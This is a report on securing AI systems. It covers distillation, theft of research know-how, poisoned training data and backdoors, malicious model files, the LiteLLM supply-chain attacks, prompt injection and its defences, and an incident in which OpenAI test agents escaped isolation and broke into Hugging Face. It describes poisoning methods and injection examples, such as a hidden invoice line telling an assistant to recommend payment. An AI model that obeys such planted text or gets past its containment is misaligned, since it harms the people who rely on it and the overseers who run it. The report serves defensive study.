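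Developers can also look for accounts that act together. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. But Anthropic also treats high volume and very repetitive prompts as signs of distillation, and many businesses use a model this way. The insurer's assistant, for example, sends the same standing instructions with thousands of claims files. To tell distillation from ordinary use, a developer has to examine its customers' traffic closely, which some customers will dislike.

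This detection works better if companies share what they observe, because distillers spread their requests over several developers, clouds and resellers and switch automatically when one blocks them. A developer that sells its model through more clouds therefore has more access points to monitor. US developers share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that uncertainty about antitrust law limits how much they share.

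Withholding the reasoning text deprives distillers of some of the best training material, but it also makes it harder for customers to see why the model reached a wrong answer. Distillers can partly get around this restriction. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. This reasoning may differ from how the model actually reached the answer, but it can still teach another model to reason.

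The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. This is the riskiest defence for customers, because an insurer wrongly suspected of distillation may go on using bad summaries of claims without knowing it. If the developer blocked the insurer instead, the insurer would know it had a problem and could complain or switch to another model. The agencies add that distillers already test answers for such tampering, so they could detect it when an honest customer does not.

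None of these defences works well against someone who buys other people's conversations with a model. Martindale describes this trade as much harder to stop than direct querying, because the questions come from real users with their own reasons for asking. Companies that buy cheap access to a model through an unknown reseller should assume that the reseller may keep or sell their prompts.

### Ordinary competition or theft

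Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. An article from Fudan University likewise attributes the American response to unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models. On this view, studying a competitor's product is normal, and a developer that sells answers still has its model and has little reason to complain when a buyer learns from them.

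Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate in itself. It objects that rivals broke its terms of service and got around its regional restrictions to cheaply and quickly acquire abilities that had cost Anthropic a great deal to develop. It adds that the copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. This is plausible, because the distillers wanted the model's skills and not its refusals, but Anthropic's statement gives no test results to support it.

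Anthropic also has a political interest here. It supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and it argues that Chinese progress that seems to show the limits have failed depends partly on copying American models.

The strongest reason to call distillation theft is how the distillers got access. Using stolen credit cards and API keys is fraud, whatever they do with the model's answers. Training on answers a customer openly paid for is closer to a breach of contract, and calling it theft would give a developer's terms of service far more power than most sellers' terms have.

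### Secrets that fit into a conversation

RAND's July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers "algorithmic insights", or new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They include methods for preparing training data, training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently. These advances are very valuable. According to the report, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

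A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, whereas stolen weights provide only one working model. The thief needs enough chips, data and skilled staff to use the method, so it is worth much more to a rival developer than to a criminal gang. Some methods lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently.

Weights take up terabytes, but the idea behind a major advance may fit into a few lines of code, which is too little data for limits on outgoing traffic to stop. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

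RAND's report lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories: malicious code, stolen credentials, breaking access controls, bypassing them, attacks through AI tools, pressure on people, access to data or networks, physical access and supply chains. RAND took 38 of the vectors from its earlier work on model weights. Three of the six new ones are forms of watching or listening, including looking over someone's shoulder. Another two are former employees and conversations designed to draw out secrets. The last is training data poisoned to make a model leak insights.

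An AI coding assistant can cause a leak without any attacker. If it can read all of a company's code, it may suggest a secret method to an employee who has no permission to see it.

The experts worried most about people. In the best-known criminal case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential material about the company's AI chips and supercomputer software into a notes app on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. At the time, he was setting up his own AI company in China. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite his 2025 indictment. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The verdict came more than two years after the uploads and cannot undo any use others had already made of the material.

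### Dividing up what people know

Since a developer cannot lock all its research knowledge in one place, RAND recommends compartmentalization, which means dividing the knowledge so that each person, team or system has only the part it needs. A spy or disgruntled employee can then reveal only that part. The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker as before. These levels add to the protection of the weights, and a developer can choose one level for its research knowledge and a different one for its weights.

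| Level | How the developer separates knowledge | Main effects on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal separation | Very few |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training, managed devices |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists and codewords | No personal devices for AI research, no removable storage, spot checks |
| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart | Remote work only from approved places, strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
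| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | No remote work on protected insights, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

Several ISL3 measures, including controls on copying text and capturing screens, are aimed at thefts like Ding's. At ISL4, developers would also have to give up AI coding assistants that run on someone else's machines. A large developer can run its own model locally, but a smaller company may have no good replacement.

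At ISL5, the developer also buys equipment for different compartments through separate channels, so that a state that has corrupted one supplier does not reach every compartment. Having more suppliers improves secrecy here because each serves only part of the company, but it does not protect against outages because no compartment gains a spare supplier.

The highest levels could also slow the research they are meant to protect. New methods often come from combining ideas from different areas, which is difficult if nobody may work in two of the top compartments. The experts broadly agreed that strong security was needed against states and that it would be expensive, but disagreed about when it was worth it. RAND's panel was not well placed to judge that trade-off, since most of its 20 members worked in security and only one was listed as an expert in AI research.

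## Tampering with data, model files, software and chips

Some attackers want to change an AI system rather than copy it. They can plant text in its training data, hide code in a model file or a software package, or alter the machines it runs on. The victim may be a developer or one of its customers, since any company that downloads an open-weight model or a free package relies on work it did not observe. Malicious instructions that a model reads while running are a separate problem.

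### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means altering training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so the developer's ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, often 0.1%. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, since 0.1% of the 260 billion tokens suited to a model of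 that size would be roughly 155,000 documents.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means the text has noticeably degraded. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work.

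Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and about 20 times that share of the smallest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Adding more clean data therefore doesn't protect a developer, and a larger collection gives the attacker more places to plant documents.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, to obey harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000, and it barely changed the model's scores on standard tests. Such attacks matter to customers as well as developers, because many companies fine-tune models on examples from outside contractors.

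The experiment does not show that someone could sabotage a leading model this way. Its largest model was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that users would soon report. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors in their 72 models would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate test, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened this behaviour. Earlier studies of whether backdoors survive later training are inconclusive. The researchers also leave open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action in one specific situation, would require more documents.

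An attacker would also need the poisoned documents to reach the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. Developers filter what they collect, but even if a filter removed nine in ten poisoned documents, the attacker would only need to plant 2,500 instead of 250.

Filters would probably catch strings of random tokens, which look nothing like normal writing, but they are less likely to catch fluent text that promotes a particular behaviour. In one study, researchers got a model to learn a secret response that appeared nowhere in its training data, so searching the data for that response would have found nothing. Testing the finished model helps only if the tester happens to try the trigger.

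### Model files that run code

A model file ought to contain only numbers and a description of how they fit together, but some formats also contain instructions. Python's pickle format, for years the usual way to save models built with the popular PyTorch software, stores the steps for rebuilding each object, and these steps can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add a step that copies passwords or downloads a program, and it will run as soon as someone loads the file. The model then works as expected, so the victim has no reason to suspect an attack.

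The simplest defence is a file format that cannot call functions. Safetensors, developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores only the weights and their labels. Recent versions of PyTorch also block unfamiliar steps in a pickle file by default. In 2025, however, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a flaw that had let a malicious file run code despite that restriction. Some models also need their own Python programs to work, even if their weights are in a safe format. Scanners that search files for dangerous functions can miss any that are not on their list.

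A careful company therefore loads an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine with no internet connection and no stored passwords. Hidden code may still run there, but the machine holds nothing worth stealing and the code cannot send anything out.

Isolation does not help if the attacker has changed the model's weights. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited the open-weight model GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, while its other answers stayed almost the same. Mithril uploaded the edited model under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The file contained no malicious code for a scanner to find. A user could have noticed the wrong name or compared the file with the original, but would have been unlikely to discover the change by chatting with the model.

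### How attackers got into LiteLLM

Software packages are harder to isolate than model files because many need passwords to work. LiteLLM, the gateway package that attackers compromised in March 2026, is an extreme case because a gateway holds the keys to every model supplier it connects to.

The attackers first compromised Trivy, a free security scanner that looks for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in the automated pipeline that builds and publishes their software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how this gave the attackers access to it. The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so it fetched a malicious one. It also ran all its steps in a shared environment that held permanent credentials for publishing new releases. The scanner could read those credentials, although it needed none of them.

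On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing the source code on GitHub, where its programmers develop it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) noted that GitHub had no release matching the newer malicious version.

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, was the first to report the attack to PyPI. It had installed the malicious version unintentionally, through an add-on for an AI code editor that depended on LiteLLM. The malware took cloud credentials, server keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted the stolen data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. On machines in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that one system manages, it also tried to read the cluster's stored secrets and install a backdoor on every computer in it.

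A simple bug exposed the malware. The malicious file ran every time Python started, and it began by starting Python again, so the copies multiplied until the machine crashed. A FutureSearch engineer traced the cause. Meanwhile, someone used the LiteLLM owner's account to close a public warning on GitHub, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first warning arrived 79 minutes after the upload of malicious versions of LiteLLM, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them. The report puts the total exposure at two hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better, because at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000.

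The number of victims is much less certain than the number of downloads, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Australian police have since charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the attack.

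### What the intruders took from Mercor

Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data, was the first organisation to confirm that the attack had led to a breach, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a volunteer service that tracks security threats. Mercor's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026).

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says that the malware gave an intruder access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. The malicious packages had been on PyPI for less than three hours on 24 March. Removing them did not cancel the passwords already stolen, so each affected company had to replace its own.

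Estimates of the loss vary. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes. A lawsuit summarised in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* lists 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, but these figures largely repeat Lapsus$'s claim and do not confirm it. In June Mercor (2026) reported that the breach affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited because many customers work on their own platforms. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a class action covering more than 40,000 people, which is under 1% of five million and so consistent with Mercor's description.

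Mercor's customers worried most that their training methods had been exposed. Meta suspended its work with the company, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. Even if a developer spends heavily on keeping its research secret, some of it can still leak through a supplier that has to know what kind of data the developer wants.

The commercial damage to Mercor seems to have been modest. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was in talks to double its valuation, months after the breach "cost it Meta". Two weeks earlier, Mercor had said that all the leading AI developers had increased their work with it. It is unclear whether Meta had come back or whether Mercor was not counting Meta among those developers.

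Someone who can copy a data supplier's files may also be able to change them. Mercor reported only that the intruder had downloaded data. But a small number of poisoned examples can be enough to corrupt a model during fine-tuning, so a developer whose supplier was breached would want to compare the data it received with a copy from before the intrusion.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with separate stages and began signing its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software). In October, attackers used the official pipeline to publish malware.

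*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this attack to a file that LiteLLM accidentally published on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. The company noticed, removed the file and decided to cancel the key, but never did. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the tool, which held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The attacker used that token to run code in LiteLLM's build systems and steal two engineers' tokens.

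The attacker then tried to make the pipeline fetch its source from a malicious copy. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the change until the attacker switched them off with the owner's token. Publishing a release normally also required approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens from two engineers. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have left more obvious traces.

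The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI on 21 October and stayed there for a little under two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. This fits a known fraud in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts and leave the account holders with the bill. Five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

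### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature lets a user check that a file is the one its publisher signed. The publisher first runs the file m through a hash function H, which turns it into a short fingerprint. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The publisher then uses a private key to compute

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

and publishes s alongside the file. A user who downloads a file m′ computes its fingerprint and checks

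Verify(public key, H(m′), s)

which succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. A large model usually consists of many files, so the publisher can list all their fingerprints in one document and sign that.

A signature check would have exposed Mithril's edited GPT-J if EleutherAI had signed the original, because Mithril did not have EleutherAI's private key. It also catches damage or tampering on a download site. But the user needs an authentic copy of the public key. LiteLLM recommends taking its key from one fixed version of its source code, which nobody can replace unnoticed.

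A valid signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is harmless. If a developer unknowingly trains a backdoor into a model by using poisoned data and then signs the model, the signature is still valid. Software signatures have the same limit. In the second attack on LiteLLM, the official pipeline both built and signed the malicious version, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*.

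Signing models is a newer practice than signing ordinary software. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for it in 2025. It is hard to say how many people use the tool, and a signature protects only users who check it.

### Pinning and waiting

Pinning means naming the exact version of a package that a system may install, instead of accepting the newest. A proper lock file also records the package's fingerprint, so nobody can substitute another file under the same version number. A user who had pinned an older version of LiteLLM would have escaped both attacks.

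PyPI used the March downloads to estimate how many LiteLLM installations are pinned to a particular version. At the usual 1,700 installations a minute, users would have installed LiteLLM about 258,000 times while the malicious versions were available. They downloaded the malicious versions 119,000 times, or 46% of that total, so PyPI concluded that between 40% and 50% of installations took the newest version. The estimate covers one package on one day and counts installations rather than companies, but it is direct evidence of what people do. Such evidence is lacking for signing and isolated loading.

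PyPI also recommends a waiting period, for example refusing any package less than three days old. This would have kept out the malware in both attacks, because PyPI removed it within hours. But the wait helps only if someone else finds the malware before it ends. Waiting can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI suggests letting those through early.

The two attacks on LiteLLM called for partly different defences.

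| Precaution | March, when attackers uploaded directly to PyPI | October, when attackers used the official pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning an earlier version | Effective | Effective |
| Waiting three days | Effective | Effective |
| Using the official Docker image | Effective | No help to anyone who fetched the newest image |
| Checking that the release came from the official pipeline | Would have raised an alarm, but LiteLLM had not set this up | Nothing looks wrong |
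| Comparing the package with the public source code | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |

Comparing packages with their source caught the most in these two cases, but it takes expertise. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the October package contained three files missing from the public source, and one added line that put them there. Four other files differed from the source harmlessly, in the same way as in earlier legitimate releases. An automatic comparison that flagged every difference would have rejected those releases too.

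### Inventories of AI components

When a company learns of an attack, it needs to know whether it uses the affected component. Many firms keep a "software bill of materials", a list of the packages and versions in each system. An AI version also lists each model and its fingerprint, the models it derives from, and its training data. The two main formats for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets.

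A good inventory of software components would have saved companies hours in March. LiteLLM was often installed as part of other software, so a company could have it without any of its programmers having heard of it. LiteLLM published scripts that searched customers' build records for the malicious versions, which helped companies that had no inventory. But an inventory cannot prevent an attack or show whether a listed component is safe.

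AI inventories are also harder to complete than software inventories. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that firms in AI supply chains often disclose little about what they depend on, and that developers increasingly train models on other models' output, which may carry no sign of its origin. The insurer from the earlier example could list the model it rents but not its training data, because the developer would not disclose it.

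The lists also tend to cover only a company's own systems. Mercor's customers could have kept perfect inventories that didn't include LiteLLM, because their supplier had installed it. To cover that risk, a developer would have to get inventories from its suppliers and keep them up to date.

### Tampered firmware and chips

Firmware is the software stored inside a device that runs before the operating system starts. Most data centre servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or reinstall the server remotely. Someone who alters the controller's firmware can control the server while it appears to work normally, and may keep that control even after the owner wipes the disks.

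Manufacturers defend against this by signing their firmware, and the server checks the signature before it starts. As with packages, the check accepts anything the manufacturer signed, including firmware with mistakes. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added one such mistake to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. It was in AMI's management software, which several large server makers use, and it let an attacker take over the controller without a password.

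Tampering during delivery has also happened. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment being shipped to foreign customers, installed surveillance tools and sent it on. Choosing a trustworthy manufacturer would not have prevented this, because the equipment was sound when it left the factory.

Claims that someone has secretly added or altered chips are much harder to prove. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards, and that some of these servers had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 accelerator. Nvidia denied there were any, and the regulator published no technical proof.

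In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan showed that tampering with a chip is possible in principle. They built a processor with a tiny hidden circuit that gave an attacker full control after the processor ran an unusual sequence of instructions. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to trigger it. Such a circuit is easiest to add at the factory, so mainly states or people working for the manufacturer could do it.

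A buyer can have chips opened and examined under a microscope, but this destroys them, so it can check only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips are bad and the buyer examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a spy has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a buyer who destroys 100 of them to examine them has about a 10% chance of finding an altered one. If the factory altered every chip, examining one would be enough, but the examiner would need the original design to compare it with, and chip makers rarely share their designs.

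A developer that rents its accelerators cannot do even this and has to rely on attestation. But a chip altered at the factory could still receive a genuine signing key and pass.

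## Protecting AI services and agents while they run

Even a model that nobody has tampered with can cause harm in service, because strangers can send it requests and write text that it reads. Whoever runs the model, usually its developer, has to secure the serving software and the accelerators. A customer has to secure its API keys, the data it connects to the model and the tools it lets the model use.

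### Ways into a running service

The software that serves AI models has bugs like any other software, but it runs on machines that hold the weights and every customer's requests. vLLM, a popular free program for running language models, had a serious bug in how it handled images. According to *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could send the server a deliberately broken image and receive an error message revealing an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that attackers can't predict their location, and this leak cut the number of guesses needed from four billion to about eight. By combining the leak with a flaw in an image decoder, the attacker could run any code on the server. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the problem. A company that runs an open-weight model has to install such fixes itself,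 whereas an API customer relies on the developer to install them.

Red Hat, a software company that builds vLLM into its products, describes another vLLM flaw in its notice *CVE-2026-54234*. One attacker's requests could crash the program and cut off every client until someone restarted it.

Sharing accelerators adds another risk. Cloud providers often run several customers' programs on one machine, each in a "container" that is supposed to isolate it from the others. In July 2025 Nvidia fixed a flaw in the software that gives containers access to its GPUs. A customer with a malicious container could have exploited the flaw to take over the machine, including other customers' models and data. A developer can avoid this risk by renting whole machines, but may then pay for capacity it doesn't use.

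API keys are often the easiest way in, because a key works for anyone who has it. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that were open to the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted the default master key or required no key. Criminals could use these gateways to run models at the owner's expense, and Wiz found flaws that allowed worse attacks. One flaw let an attacker open a session with a made-up key, and another let anyone who was logged in run code with full control of the machine. From there, an attacker could steal the gateway owner's cloud credentials.

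The data and tools connected to a model determine how much damage a successful attack can do. If the insurer's assistant uses one account that can open every claims file, anyone who gains control of the assistant can read them all. More damage is possible if the assistant is an agent, meaning a model that plans its own steps and uses tools to carry them out. An agent that can send email or approve payments may act on a wrong answer, for example by paying a claim that should have been refused.

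### How a document can take control

Suppose a claimant sends the insurer a repair invoice with a line of white text on a white background. The claims handler cannot see the line, but the assistant reads it. The line is an instruction to describe the claim as fully checked and recommend payment. This is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read.

The attack works because a language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers overcame by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to follow the user's instructions over any in a document, but this training creates only a tendency,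 which a well-worded document can overcome.

Attack success rates in tests range from under 1% to 99%, largely because the tests give attackers very different opportunities. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled a large collection of injections, mostly from live websites, and tried 1,024 of them on seven models. An AI attacker then repeatedly rewrote each failed injection, using the target model's responses as a guide.

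In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents work on each attack, sharing notes and copying one another's best attempts. An attack succeeded if the target model took a specific action unrelated to its task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutoring session. The researchers chose harmless actions so that a model could not pass the test just by recognising danger. They also switched off Google's protections outside the model.

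Other tests used human attackers or prepared text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the model did something harmful and concealed it from the user. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), researchers planted instructions in industrial documents such as product specifications.

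| Test | What the attacker could do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web injections as found (Chen and colleagues) | Use the original text only | 0.5% to 4% of tasks |
| The same injections, rewritten (Chen and colleagues) | Try up to 64 times | 31% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 95% for Kimi K2 |
| Public contest (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*) | See the whole conversation and keep trying | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
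| Industrial documents (*When the Spec Sheet Lies*) | Plant prepared instructions | 65% of trials |
| Cooperating AI attackers (Kurakin and colleagues) | Try up to 320 times | 34% of scenarios for Gemini 4 Argon, 99% for three open-weight models |

The low success rates in the contest are for single attempts, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would give the attacker about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because some injections will never work and an attacker learns from failures.

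The insurer should take the tests with repeated attempts most seriously, because a fraudster can rent the same model, refine the invoice at home and send it only once. The fraudster would probably do somewhat worse than the researchers, since the insurer's standing instructions and other protections are secret.

More capable models are also better attackers. Gemini 4 Argon broke through its own defences within 150 attempts in 13% of scenarios, while three weaker Gemini models never did. Attackers also improve with practice. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon succeeded in 66% of scenarios with a fixed list of methods and 95% when it could add successful methods to the list.

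A customer that switches from Gemini 4 Argon to one of the open-weight models in the test keeps its files away from a model developer, but its assistant becomes much easier for an attacker to control through a document. The insurer would have to weigh these two threats to its customers' secrets against each other.

### Why filters are not enough

Many companies put a filter in front of the model, usually a second model that checks incoming text for injections. Chen and colleagues tested 16 general models as filters and trained a small detector of their own. The table gives results for ordinary web pages, with the share of injections missed calculated from their published accuracy figures.

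| Filter | Injections missed | Harmless pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | About 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 20% | 4.0% |
| The small detector | About 2% | 1.4% |

The small detector is also cheap, at about 18 cents per 1,000 pages against at least $19 for leading general models. But the researchers trained and tested it on pages from the same collection, so it may do worse on other pages. It did worse even on the same pages when the researchers converted them to Markdown, a simpler text format, wrongly flagging 7.4% of the harmless ones.

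Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection. Out of 100,000 pages, the small detector would catch 98 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 1,350 harmless ones. If the company blocks every flagged page, its staff lose useful material. If someone checks each flagged page, about 14 in every 15 will turn out to be harmless.

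An attacker who can test a filter can keep rewriting the text until it gets through. Filters stop careless attacks, which may be most attacks, but a company cannot assume a page is safe just because it passed a filter.

Telling a model to watch for injections while it works is also not enough. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, the same model recognised the attack when asked to classify the page. A separate check is therefore useful even if it uses the same model.

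### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Since some prompt injections will succeed, a company has to design its agents so that a successful one gains the attacker little. The better defences work even when the model obeys the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies should not rely on making the model more resistant.

The simplest safeguard is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The insurer's assistant could open only the file that the handler is working on, and could not change it. A hidden instruction to email all claims files to a stranger would then fail. But the assistant also could not do useful things that nobody planned for, such as noticing that the same garage has sent suspicious invoices in a dozen other claims. Someone also has to set the permissions for each task and update them when the work changes.

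Giving an AI assistant read-only access stops attacks that alter something, such as a file or a message, but an attack can still make the assistant give its handler a false summary. Among Chen and colleagues' rewritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, those meant to alter something succeeded 8% of the time, while those meant only to change the answer succeeded 41% of the time.

A more ambitious defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built such a system, CaMeL, for *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). At the insurer it would work like this:

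1. One model sees only the handler's request and writes a plan, for example to read the invoice, extract the amount and draft a letter to the customer.
2. Another model reads the invoice. It has no tools and can only return the values that the plan asks for.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and keeps track of where each value came from. It can refuse to send a letter to an address that came from the invoice, for instance.

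Hidden text in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never saw it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, a fairly small drop from the 84% completed by an undefended system. The drop is likely to be larger for work in which the agent has to read a document before it can decide what to do next. The design prevents the agent from carrying out a request such as "do what this email asks".

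CaMeL also cannot guarantee that the extracted values are correct. Instructions planted in the invoice could still make the second model report €9,000 instead of €900. In the tests for *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, planted instructions to falsify the output succeeded most often, in 74% to 97% of trials depending on the task. For large sums, the insurer still needs someone to check the invoice.

Human approval is most useful for actions nobody can undo, such as paying money, deleting records or sending a message outside the company. It takes staff time and makes the agent wait, so an agent working overnight would stop at the first payment. People who approve hundreds of routine steps also stop reading them. Tighter permissions help, because an agent confined to a small, safe area needs to ask less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its coding agent in this way had cut approval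 requests by 84% in internal use. The approver should see the actual payment or message, since a hijacked agent could describe it misleadingly.

Logging barely reduces an agent's usefulness. A log of what the agent read and which tools it used lets a company identify which document caused a bad action and which other cases the document affected. But the log also contains customers' data, so the company has to protect the log too, and it has to pay someone to review it.

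### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another. OpenAI says the agents obtained credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. It concluded that test systems need several independent barriers, because a developer has to assume that capable agents will get through any single one.

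OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such a test. The risk to an ordinary customer is therefore much lower, but not zero. No outsider had hijacked the agents at OpenAI, so a company should limit its agents' permissions even if they never read untrusted text.

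### Less time to install fixes

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 websites.

AI also shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and the first attack. Researchers once needed weeks or months to turn a flaw into a working attack and can now do it in hours, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. When flaws in the web programming language PHP became public on 21 October 2026, some operators took their websites offline because they doubted they could install the fix before attackers used the flaws.

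Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready offers less protection than it used to. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. An attacker with the same rough idea could have used the flaw before the fix came out.

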